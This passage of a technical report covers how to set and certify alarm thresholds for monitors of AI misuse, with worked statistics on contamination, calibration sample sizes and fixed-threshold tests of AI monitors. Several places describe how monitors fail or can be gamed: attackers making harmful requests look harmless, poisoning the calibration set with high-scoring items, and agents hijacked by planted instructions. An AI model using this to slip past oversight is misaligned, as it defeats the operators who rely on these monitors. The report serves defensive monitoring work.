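| Han and colleagues | 0.03% (30 of 95,156) | 40% (1,679 of 4,207) |

The median share of anomalies in the *ADBench* datasets is 5%. In ten datasets that Han and colleagues added from images and text, they mostly treated one class as normal and sampled anomalies from the other classes until anomalies made up 5% of the data. The lowest share in any dataset, 0.03%, is about three times the base rate of 1 in 10,000 used in this report's examples. Han and colleagues cut large datasets down to 10,000 items, and a proportionate sample of the dataset with the lowest share would contain about three anomalies. Studies of how anomalies in the training data affect detectors typically cover shares from 0 to 20%, according to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025).

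### The case for comparing rankings first

There is a reasonable argument for this practice. A threshold determines which items a detector flags but not how it ranks them, so researchers can compare rankings first. Whoever deploys the detector can choose a threshold later, when they know how harmful misses and false alarms are and what share of items are anomalies. The detector with the better ranking should then also flag items better.

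Moving the threshold leaves the ranking unchanged, but the share of anomalies can change it, because an unsupervised detector learns what is normal from data that contains the anomalies. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching* describes this for a family of neural networks whose training lowers the score of every training item, including the anomalies. When the training data was contaminated, the standard versions of these networks performed worse than all the classical methods in the comparison.

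Han and colleagues found the same weakness more generally by copying the anomalies in each dataset until there were six times as many. The median AUC of the unsupervised methods fell by 16%, but their AUPRC improved because anomalies had also become more common in the test data. For methods that learned from fully labeled data, the median AUC changed by only 0.13%. Most AI monitors also learn from labeled examples, so this problem should affect them much less.

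Choosing a threshold later requires information that the user may never get. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) observe in *Anomaly Detection* that most proposed detectors include no way to learn a threshold. *DQS* (2025), a paper on anomalies in time series, notes that many papers on "unsupervised" detection use labels to set the threshold, for example at the point with the highest F1. Such methods are no longer unsupervised, and a user without labels should expect a lower F1 than the published one.

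A detector with a higher AUC is guaranteed to produce better flags only if its ROC curve dominates the other detector's, even when the true contamination ratio is known. Monitors A and C from the section on AUC have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.95. If 1,000 of 10 million exchanges are harmful and each monitor flags exactly 1,000, about 600 of A's flags would be correct, but only about 1 of C's.

Fourure and colleagues trained a standard detector, a one-class support vector machine, on a dataset of network connections in which 19.7% of the items counted as anomalies. Its AUC of 0.736 meant that it ranked items considerably better than chance. They then set the threshold so that the detector flagged the correct share of the training data. Its F1 on the test data was 0.102, whereas flagging the same share at random would have given about 0.197. The detector did worse than random at this threshold because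 too many normal items had the very highest scores.

Considering the threshold and the ranking separately still helps find a fault. The fraud-screening service from the first section needed a new threshold, while Fourure and colleagues' detector needed to rank its highest-scoring cases better. A benchmark that reports only AUC cannot reveal either fault.

### How the test set can inflate F1

Fourure and colleagues recommend AUC because F1 and AUPRC depend on the proportion of anomalies in the test set. They show that researchers can raise both scores without improving the detector. The detectors they consider train only on normal items, so when researchers split a dataset, they can't use the anomalies in the training part for training. Some researchers move these anomalies to the test set to avoid wasting them, which raises the proportion of anomalies there. Reserving fewer normal items for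 testing raises it further.

The next table shows the effect on the network data. The anomaly shares in the second and third rows follow from how Fourure and colleagues built the test sets.

| Test set | Share of anomalies | F1 | AUPRC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 20% | 0.102 | 0.299 | 0.736 |
| 20% of the data, plus the unused anomalies | 55% | 0.762 | 0.653 | 0.735 |
| 5% of the data, plus the unused anomalies | 83% | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.735 |

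Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on the last test set raised F1 further, to 0.971. One paper could report 0.971 and another 0.102 for the same kind of detector on the same data. Even 0.940 is only slightly better than the F1 of 0.91 that comes from flagging everything when 83% of the items are anomalies.

The effect is smaller but still large when anomalies are rare. On a thyroid dataset with 2.5% anomalies, the same changes raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.647 and then to 0.781, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93.

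Campos and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy. They adjust a measure for chance by subtracting the value that a random ranking would get and dividing by the largest possible improvement over that value. For AUPRC, the random value is the share of anomalies:

adjusted AUPRC = (AUPRC − π) / (1 − π)

For the three rows of the table, this gives about 0.13, 0.23 and 0.24. These adjusted values still rise, but far less than the original ones.

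AUC is therefore a good choice for comparing results across papers whose test sets differ, but it leaves out the change in precision that operators experience. The F1 and AUPRC values in the table would be less misleading if each came with the test set's share of anomalies and the threshold used, which Fourure and colleagues say papers often fail to specify.

### Setting a threshold without labels

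*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes three ways to set a threshold, each of which requires some input. The user can tune the threshold on labeled data, flag a known fraction of items, or use a method called peaks over threshold. This method fits a curve to the highest scores and extrapolates to the score that only a chosen share of items should exceed, such as 1 in 10,000. It needs no labels and makes few assumptions about how the rest of the scores are distributed.

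The user still chooses the share. If nearly all the data is normal, that share is approximately the FPR, so the user can use peaks over threshold to keep to a false-alarm budget. The method doesn't estimate how many anomalies there are.

*K⁴* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in computer logs, discusses setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of the training scores, such as the 95th. If the training data is clean, this gives an FPR of about 5%, or about 500,000 false alarms a day in the service with 10 million exchanges. The paper also describes an alternative, which is to assume that the scores follow a known distribution and calculate the threshold from it. But the distribution's shape depends on the detector, so a formula that suits one detector may not suit another.

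Hidden anomalies can also distort a threshold based on supposedly normal data. *DQS* points out that they raise the highest score, so a threshold based on that score is too high and the detector misses more anomalies. *DQS* instead has a person label a small number of well-chosen items.

*Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) uses two thresholds and leaves items that score between them undecided, because normal and anomalous scores overlap there. An operator could send those items for a closer check, as Google DeepMind's system does with mid-range scores. The paper lists common alternatives, including the threshold with the best F1, which requires labeled anomalies, and a threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the average normal score, which requires items known to be normal.

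Masakuna and colleagues remove anomalies from the training data without knowing the contamination ratio. Across 8 detectors and 10 datasets, this raised F1 by 11.2% on average. The method addresses the damage that anomalies do to the ranking during training, but users still have to decide how many items to flag in new data.

### Estimating the ratio from the scores

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the contamination ratio. PyThresh, a companion library to PyOD, collects methods for finding a natural cutoff in the scores, so users don't have to guess the ratio. For example, one method flags scores more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the third quartile. The share of items flagged is then an estimate of the ratio.

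Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, developed a method that returns a probability distribution over possible ratios instead of a single number. It has four steps:

1. Ten different detectors score every item. Each item becomes a list of ten numbers, which the method puts on a common scale.
2. A statistical model sorts these lists into clusters. The model is a Dirichlet-process Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters and infers from the data how many it needs. Perini and colleagues assume that each cluster is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous.
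3. The method orders the clusters from most to least anomalous and calculates the probability that exactly the first k are anomalous.
4. For each k, it adds up the shares of the data in the first k clusters. Weighting these totals by their probabilities gives the distribution of the ratio.

The method ranks the clusters by a value r. For each of the ten detectors, it divides a cluster's mean score by one plus the standard deviation of its scores, and r is the average of the ten results. A cluster ranks high if its scores are high and consistent.

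A cluster can be anomalous only if every cluster above it in the order is. Given that the cluster just above it is anomalous, the probability that cluster k is anomalous too is

P(k | k − 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ + δ × r))

The method calculates τ and δ from the user's estimates of how likely it is that the data has no anomalies and how likely it is that more than 15% of the data is anomalous. Perini and colleagues set both estimates to 1%. They also cap the ratio at 25%, on the grounds that anomalies must be rare.

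Suppose the three most anomalous clusters contain 1%, 2% and 5% of the data. The first is anomalous with probability 0.99, the second with probability 0.6 if the first is, and the third with probability 0.1 if the second is. All later clusters are normal. The possible ratios are then:

| Anomalous clusters | Probability | Contamination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0% |
| First only | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 1% |
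| First two | 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.535 | 3% |
| First three | 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.059 | 8% |

The mean is about 2.5%, and a user who needs a single threshold would flag that share of the items. In the full method, the share of data in each cluster is also uncertain, which widens the distribution further.

Perini and colleagues tested the method on 20 benchmark datasets and 2 sets of wind-turbine measurements, and compared it with 21 threshold estimators from PyThresh. The mean of the distribution had an average absolute error of 0.026, compared with 0.033 for the next-best estimator. The method's uncertainty was also realistic, in that the probability it gave for the true ratio lying in a range was always within 10 percentage points of the actual frequency.

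They then used the estimated ratios to set thresholds. F1 averaged 11.7% lower than with the true ratio, compared with 13.1% lower for the best competing method. The results varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. In a quarter of the cases, the estimate gave a higher F1 than the true ratio because a slightly wrong ratio happened to offset mistakes in the detectors' rankings.

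This comparison measured only the loss from getting the ratio wrong. For each dataset, Perini and colleagues used the detectors with the highest F1 at the true ratio, and identifying those detectors required labels. An operator without labels would not know which of the ten detectors to use, so the total loss could be larger.

### An error of 0.026 when harm is rare

Perini and colleagues write that their estimates "effectively solve the question of where to threshold the predictions". This is overstated but not absurd for datasets in which several percent of the items are anomalous, since the method did better than all 21 alternatives and the average loss was moderate. The claim fails for rare misuse, because an error of 0.026 is 260 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

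The next table assumes a perfect ranking and an estimate that is too high by 0.026. In a service with 10 million exchanges a day, this produces 260,000 false alarms a day in every row.

| True ratio | Estimated ratio | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% | 79% | 0.88 |
| 5% | 7.6% | 66% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 3.6% | 28% | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 2.61% | 0.38% | 0.008 |

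An error in the estimated ratio that is tolerable at a true ratio of 10% makes the flags almost worthless at 0.01%. Average absolute error is also the wrong way to judge an estimator when harm is this rare, because an estimator that always returned zero would have an error of only 0.0001, but a detector using it would never flag anything.

The 0.026 error is an average over datasets with mostly much higher contamination ratios, so the error might be smaller in real traffic. But the method's assumptions make it unlikely to be small enough. With the default answers to the two questions, the method gives the most unusual cluster a 99% chance of being anomalous, whatever it contains. If that cluster holds 1% of the traffic, the estimate will be at least about 1%, even if the cluster consists of people writing in an uncommon language or pasting in strange file formats. The method estimates the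 share of items that are unusual, which equals the base rate of harm only if the unusual items are the harmful ones.

Perini and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They say nobody should expect to identify the ratio exactly without labels, and they attribute the method's success to strong assumptions. They also warn that the distribution can be wide or have several peaks, and suggest that users draw on other knowledge to choose between the peaks. An operator can see from a wide distribution that the estimate is unreliable, but not which threshold to use.

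### Why unlabeled scores cannot determine the ratio

Better estimators would still need assumptions, because different contamination ratios can produce exactly the same scores. Finding the share of each group in a mixture of two groups is a general problem that statisticians call mixture proportion estimation.

Suppose an operator knows exactly how harmless exchanges score, which is more than the unsupervised setting provides. Of the harmless exchanges, 90% score low, 9% medium and 1% high. The operator counts how many of a day's 10 million exchanges received each score and considers two explanations for the counts. In the first, 1,000 exchanges are harmful and all of them score high. In the second, 2,000 are harmful, of which half score high and the other half have the same mix of scores as harmless exchanges.

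| Score | Harmless, if 1,000 are harmful | Harmful | Harmless, if 2,000 are harmful | Harmful | Total in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,999,100 | 0 | 8,998,200 | 900 | 8,999,100 |
| Medium | 899,910 | 0 | 899,820 | 90 | 899,910 |
| High | 99,990 | 1,000 | 99,980 | 1,010 | 100,990 |

The totals are identical, so no calculation based on them can tell the two cases apart. More data would not help, because the two mixtures would still be the same. If the operator flags every high score, the monitor catches all the harm in the first case but only 50.5% of it in the second. Even reviewing every flag would barely distinguish the cases, since the operator would find 1,000 harmful exchanges in the first and 1,010 in the second.

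The construction works for any monitor. Let P₀ be the distribution of harmless scores and P₁ that of harmful ones. Doubling the base rate while replacing P₁ with an equal mixture of P₁ and P₀ leaves the total unchanged:

(1 − 2π) × P₀ + 2π × (½P₁ + ½P₀) = (1 − π) × P₀ + π × P₁

Diluting P₁ further allows higher base rates. In the extreme case, every exchange could be harmful and the totals would be the same, if harmful exchanges have the same score distribution as the traffic as a whole. An operator who doesn't know how harmless exchanges score can't rule out low base rates either, since all the high-scoring exchanges might be harmless.

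*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) studies the setting in which the user has a clean sample of normal items and a second, unlabeled sample that may contain anomalies. To estimate the share of anomalies, the paper assumes that the distribution of anomalies does not contain a portion that looks exactly like the distribution of normal items. This assumption rules out the case with 2,000 harmful exchanges, in which half of the harm is indistinguishable from harmless use.

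*Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) reaches a unique answer in a similar way, by choosing the largest share of the known group that fits the data. If the known group is harmless traffic, this gives the smallest base rate that fits. In the example, the answer would be 1 in 10,000 whether there are 1,000 or 2,000 harmful exchanges, which is correct in the first case but half the true rate in the second. The method in effect estimates only the harm that the scores can distinguish from harmless use.

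That assumption is risky for misuse. People evading a monitor try to make their requests look harmless, and if they succeed, the estimate falls although the amount of harm does not. Perini and colleagues make a related assumption when they treat each cluster as entirely normal or entirely anomalous. Harmful exchanges that score like harmless ones would end up in the normal clusters.

A clean sample does determine some things without any such condition. At each score s, the density of the traffic divided by the density of harmless exchanges is

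p(s) / p₀(s) = 1 − π + π × L(s)

where L(s) is the likelihood ratio from the previous section. If there is any harm at all, this quantity rises whenever L(s) does, so it puts the items in the same order. Blanchard and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish the clean sample from the unlabeled one, which approximates the best possible ranking even though nobody has labeled an anomaly. They then set the threshold by a false-alarm budget.

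## How much harmless data a false-alarm budget needs

An operator can keep to a false-alarm budget using only a sample of harmless items, but a smaller budget requires a larger sample. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 0.1%, the operator needs at least 2,995 independent harmless items. For an FPR of 0.01%, the minimum is 29,956.

### Why matching the sample is not enough

The obvious method is to score the harmless items and set the threshold so that the budgeted share of them lies above it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 items, about half of them harmless. For each dataset, the study used the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the harmless items exceeded. The true FPR was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation,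 which averages the FPR over several parts of the data, did no better.

The failures come from chance. A sample contains too few high scores about as often as it contains too many, and when it contains too few, the threshold ends up too low. To be confident of staying within the budget, an operator has to set a stricter threshold than the one that just meets the budget on the sample.

### The order-statistic method

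Tong and colleagues' solution uses a calibration set of n harmless items not used to train the monitor. The operator sorts these items' scores and uses the r-th highest as the threshold, flagging only items that score strictly above it. Statisticians call a score picked by its rank an order statistic.

To see how r determines the risk, let α be the budget and let x be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. The FPR is over budget only if the threshold is below x, which happens only if fewer than r of the n calibration scores are above x. Each score has a probability α of being above x, so the number above it follows a binomial distribution:

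P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1

The operator chooses an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and takes the largest r that keeps this sum at or below δ. The calculation works for any classifier and any score distribution. Tied scores can only make the true FPR lower than the bound, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* explains.

The strictest choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. The FPR then exceeds the budget only if all n scores are below x, which has a probability of (1 − α)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the minimum sample size:

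n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Minimum n at 95% confidence | Minimum n at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small budgets, the minimum number of harmless exchanges needed at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the budget. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day and allows only ten false alarms a day needs an FPR of one in a million, and therefore a sample of about 3 million harmless exchanges.

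With fewer harmless items than the minimum, even setting the threshold at the highest score does not give the required confidence that the monitor will stay within budget. If the operator has 1,000 harmless exchanges and a budget of 0.01%, that threshold gives only 9.5% confidence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a test of a web-browsing agent with 23 independent harmless calibration items, but even a 10% budget requires 29. The monitor had no usable threshold and had to abstain, so its FPR was zero only because it flagged nothing.

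The minimum applies only to the calibration set, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. More training data can reduce misses but does not affect the FPR guarantee. The calibration items must also be independent. A thousand exchanges with one user provide much less information about harmless traffic than one exchange with each of a thousand users.

### What a small sample costs in missed harm

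The minimum sample is enough to certify a threshold, but that threshold is usually much stricter than the budget requires. The average FPR at the r-th highest score is r / (n + 1). The next table shows this for a budget of 0.1% at 95% confidence. The last column gives the TPR at that FPR for the example monitor from the section on threshold rules.

| Harmless items | Threshold | Average FPR | TPR at that FPR |
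|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.033% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% | 68% |
| Unlimited | Exact | 0.1% | 70% |

The certificate covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave every item a random score could pass at a 5% budget with the same 59 items, but it would catch no more than about 5% of the harm. Monitor C from the section on AUC would pass at a 0.1% budget and catch 1% of the harm.

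Bounding the TPR requires a separate sample of harmful items. Tong and colleagues hold out some harmful items and plot a range for the TPR at each certified FPR. The same arithmetic applies, so showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of harm takes 59 independent harmful items if the monitor catches all of them, and more if it misses any. Those items must also resemble the harm in real traffic, which an operator cannot check for kinds of misuse that nobody has found yet.

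### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a closely related method that treats each flag as a statistical test. A new item's conformal p-value measures how unusual its score would be for a harmless item:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the new item is harmless, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that p ≤ α is therefore at most α, so an operator who flags items with p ≤ α keeps the average FPR within the budget. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a 0.1% budget requires only 999 harmless items, about a third of the number in the table above.

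The sample can be smaller because the guarantee is weaker. The FPR is within the budget on average over possible calibration sets, but the operator has only one. With 999 items and a 0.1% budget, the threshold is the highest score, and the FPR has a 37% chance of being over budget. In general, the FPR for a given calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α × (n + 1) rounded down. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 items, a 1% target can produce an FPR above 1.5%. Under this distribution, the chance of that is about 3%.

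With n harmless items and a false-alarm budget of α, the spread of the false-positive rate is roughly 1 / √(n × α) as a fraction of the budget. For a 0.1% budget, the spread is about 32% of the budget with 10,000 items and 10% with 100,000.

Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for the operator's own calibration set at every threshold at once, with a chosen level of confidence. These let an operator move the threshold after seeing the traffic. With 1,000 calibration items and 90% confidence, the bound on the FPR at the highest score is 0.46%, compared with 0.23% for an operator who committed to that threshold in advance.

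Conformal p-values also let an operator aim for a target precision without supplying a base rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m items from smallest to largest. If the operator will accept a share f of false flags, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × f / m, and flags the first k items. About m × p harmless items should have a p-value of p or less, so if k items do, the share of false flags is about m × p / k. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false flags is at most f, counting a batch with no flags as zero.

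The procedure works by comparing the number of high scores in current traffic with the number expected from harmless items alone. When harm is rare, a small error in that expected number matters a great deal. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and an FPR of 0.1%, the example monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and catches about 700 harmful exchanges. If the FPR is really 0.11%, there will be another 1,000 false alarms, which the procedure will count as harmful. The proven guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it doesn't protect an operator whose own set happens to be misleading.

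### Extrapolating from too few scores

An operator with 1,000 harmless exchanges and a 0.01% false-alarm budget has to estimate a threshold that probably none of those exchanges reached. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, does this by assuming how the highest scores are distributed. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces the theory's development to the 1953 North Sea flood, after which Dutch scientists had to work out how high a dike must be to make flooding extremely unlikely.

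Siffer and colleagues' algorithm, SPOT, applies the peaks-over-threshold method to a stream of data. It usually starts with about 1,000 unlabeled values and sets a preliminary threshold t that 2% of them exceed. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high t approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(score > t + y, given score > t) ≈ (1 + γ × y / σ)^(−1/γ)

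Here σ is the scale of the excesses and γ describes the shape of the tail. If γ is negative, scores have an upper limit. If it is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially, and if it is positive, the tail is heavier, so very high scores are more common. SPOT estimates both parameters from the m scores above t and solves for the final threshold:

threshold = t + (σ / γ) × [(α × n / m)^(−γ) − 1]

With 1,000 scores, 20 exceed t, and the threshold depends heavily on γ. For a 0.01% budget, it is t + 3.3σ if γ is −0.2, t + 5.3σ if γ is 0, and t + 9.4σ if γ is 0.2. An estimate of γ from 20 excesses has a standard error of about 0.2, so all three values could easily fit the same data. If the operator assumes γ is 0 but it is actually 0.2, the FPR is 0.054%, and a service with 10 million exchanges a day gets about 5,400 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. If γ is actually −0.2, the threshold is higher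 than any harmless exchange can score, so the monitor misses harm that a lower threshold would catch within the budget.

*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) notes a trade-off in choosing t. A high t leaves too few excesses for a stable estimate, while a low t lets ordinary scores distort the fit. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also starts from the top 2% of scores, but requires at least 30 excesses, and therefore about 1,500 scores. It then targets a tail probability of 1%, which is well within the range of the data. Going from 2% to 0.01% is a much longer extrapolation. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), a study of extreme rainfall, warns that a model that closely fits the data above a moderate threshold might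 still give the wrong frequencies for much rarer events.

In Siffer and colleagues' simulations with normally distributed data and a target FPR of 0.1%, the average error in the threshold was small and shrank as more data arrived. But a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the FPR. For normal scores, setting the threshold 5% too low raises the FPR from 0.1% to 0.17%.

SPOT also assumes that the values are independent, come from a distribution that does not change, and form a single peak. Harmless AI traffic can easily violate the last assumption. Suppose security researchers account for 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges and their legitimate questions all score very high. A sample of 1,000 exchanges has a 61% chance of containing none of theirs, and the group's existence cannot be inferred from the other scores. In the service with 10 million exchanges, this group alone could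 cause about 5,000 false alarms a day. The order-statistic method needs so much data because it allows for such groups.

The same difficulty arises for misses. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, use extreme value theory to keep the miss rate far below 1/N when only N harmful examples are available. They prove this can work if the tail is not heavy and approaches the assumed shape quickly, but the log-normal distribution approaches it too slowly. They call their analysis "an optimistic scenario". *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes a threshold set by extreme value theory as "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". An operator who uses such a threshold should test it on other harmless data. Confirming a 0.01% FPR without further assumptions again takes at least 29,956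 items.

### Harm in the calibration set

A large AI service that handles 10 million exchanges a day receives 29,956 of them in a little over four minutes. But nobody has checked that they are harmless, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about three of them are harmful. A good monitor gives those three high scores, which raises the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score in the sample, the three harmful exchanges reduce the example monitor's average TPR from about 31% to 19%.

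A larger sample helps because the threshold no longer depends on one or two scores. But even with an unlimited unlabeled sample, the operator fixes the flag rate instead of the FPR. The next table shows the example monitor's TPR in that case.

| False-alarm budget | Clean sample | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 41% | 10% |

The loss is small when the rate of harmful exchanges is far below the false-alarm budget, but when it is ten times the budget, most harmful exchanges fall below the threshold.

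*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured this effect on six image datasets with a target FPR of 1%. It also tested two ways of cleaning the calibration set. One removes the highest-scoring items without checking whether they are outliers, in proportion to the true share of outliers. The other has a person label the 50 highest-scoring items and removes only the real outliers.

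| Outliers in calibration set | FPR, no cleaning | FPR, highest scores removed | FPR, top 50 labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Without cleaning, the FPR stayed within the budget but the detector missed more outliers. A clean calibration set would have raised the TPR by 17%, 55% and 96% in relative terms, from the first row to the last. Automatically removing the highest scores also removed normal items, so the threshold became too low. Labeling the 50 highest-scoring items recovered most of the lost detections. Labeling 50 items at random and keeping only the normal ones was useless, because it left too few items to support a 1% budget.

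Bashari and colleagues' proof for the labeling method holds only if the number of labels is at most α × (n + 1), where α is the false-alarm budget and n is the size of the calibration set. With 50 labels and a 0.1% budget, the calibration set needs about 50,000 exchanges, which is a realistic amount of work for an AI company. In one experiment, the method met its target even with more labels than the proof allows.

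Contamination could instead raise the FPR slightly if the harmful items scored lower than harmless ones, for example because an attacker had designed them to. Bashari and colleagues' bound implies that if the calibration set has one harmful item for every 100 harmless ones, the FPR can rise from 1% to at most about 1.01%. An attacker could do far more damage with high-scoring items. For a 0.1% budget and 10,000 exchanges, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, so five harmful exchanges with extremely high scores are enough to determine it.

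Another remedy, used in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021), is to leave the mislabeled items in the sample and choose a lower-ranking score as the threshold. How much lower depends on how much of the sample is mislabeled, so an operator who uses unlabeled traffic still needs to know something about the base rate.

### Repeated chances to alarm

A monitor that checks every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has an FPR of p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in s steps is

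1 − (1 − p)^s

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* works this out for an FPR of 5% per step:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Stricter thresholds have the same problem when tasks are long. With an FPR of 0.01% per step, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm.

Steps in one task are seldom independent, so the FPR per step doesn't determine how many harmless tasks the monitor will interrupt. If the FPR is p per step and a task has s steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task can be as low as p, when the monitor flags either every step or none, and as high as s × p, when it never flags more than one step.

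The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks, by recording the highest score in each harmless task and applying the order-statistic method to those maximums. For a budget of 1% of tasks, 299 independent tasks are enough, no matter how the steps within a task depend on each other. For ten-step tasks, calibrating on single steps would require an FPR of about 0.1% per step, and therefore 2,981 independent steps. The calibration tasks should be about as long as the real ones, because a longer task has more chances to produce a high score.

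The unit also matters for interpreting published results. Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on network traffic with a false-alarm target of 0.01%. It caught 86% of attack traffic, with an FPR of just under 4%. The target applied to 50-millisecond time windows, but an alarm flagged every connection in the window, including the harmless ones.

### When harmless traffic changes

These guarantees all assume that new harmless items come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A rise in misuse doesn't violate this assumption, but new users, new uses of the service or an update to the monitor can. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold certified to have an FPR of at most 8.9% had an FPR of 18.7% on test tasks, a gap that chance would produce less than 0.2% of the time. A larger calibration set would not have prevented this, because it would only have described the old traffic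 more precisely.

Some methods adjust the threshold continuously. DSPOT, a version of SPOT for changing data, subtracts a moving average and sets a threshold on the remainder. On satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the largest swings were upward for about 8,000 minutes and then mostly downward. The upper threshold stayed too high afterward because DSPOT kept all the earlier peaks. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, but this leaves less data for estimating a rare score.

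Recalibrating by the order-statistic method involves a similar trade-off. Reviewers who check 1,000 exchanges a day would take 30 days to confirm that 29,956 are harmless, and by then the traffic may have changed. Using recent unlabeled traffic avoids the delay, but then a surge in misuse raises the threshold when the monitor should be catching more. Labeling only the highest-scoring exchanges in each new sample is a reasonable compromise, because those determine the threshold.

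## How AI monitors perform at a fixed threshold

AI monitors have two advantages over unsupervised anomaly detectors. Developers usually train them on labeled examples of harm, so a monitor doesn't have to treat whatever is unusual as harmful. Developers also have plenty of ordinary traffic, nearly all of it harmless, and can use it to set a threshold that fits a false-alarm budget. But many of the harmful examples are synthetic, so the measured TPR may not apply to real misuse, and the base rate is still unknown. Recent tests show that these monitors, too, can have a high AUC but perform poorly at the threshold in use.

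### High AUC and low TPR

Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* compares AUC with results at a fixed threshold in four settings. Gao used the order-statistic method to set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, at 95% confidence, and applied them unchanged to the test data. The monitors had different targets:

- High-stakes inputs: whether a lot is at stake in a user's request.
- Refusals: whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, will refuse a request.
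- Hijacked agents: whether an AI agent that has just read an attacker's planted instruction will carry it out.
- Web agents: whether an agent working in customer-management software will fail its task.

Only the hijacked-agent setting involves an attack. In the others, TPR and FPR refer to items with and without the property the monitor looks for. The table covers monitors that combine the text with the model's internal values. The last two columns each give the FPR on the test data, then the TPR.

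| Setting | Negative calibration items | AUC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Hijacked agents | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
| Web agents | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao set a minimum TPR of 80% before analyzing the thresholds, and no monitor reached it at both budgets. The web-agent monitor had too little calibration data to set a threshold, so AUC is the only result for it.

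The TPR for high-stakes inputs was low partly because the calibration set was small. With 69 items, only a threshold at the highest score could be certified to meet a 5% FPR budget, and the FPR at that threshold was 0.7%. The threshold for the 10% budget had an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 74%. With more calibration data, the monitor could have caught at least 74% of the positives in this test set without exceeding a 5% FPR.

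In the refusal setting, calibration mattered less. A monitor that used only internal values had a TPR of 72% at the certified 5% threshold. Setting the threshold to match the calibration sample, with no safety margin, raised the TPR only to 75%. The main problem was that too many negative items scored as high as positive ones.

AUC also obscured how much the internal values helped. For high-stakes inputs, a text-only monitor had an AUC of 0.940, just 0.017 below the combined monitor's. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor had a TPR of 38%, compared with 64% for the combined monitor. This comparison slightly favors the combined monitor because its threshold allowed an FPR of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% for the text-only monitor.

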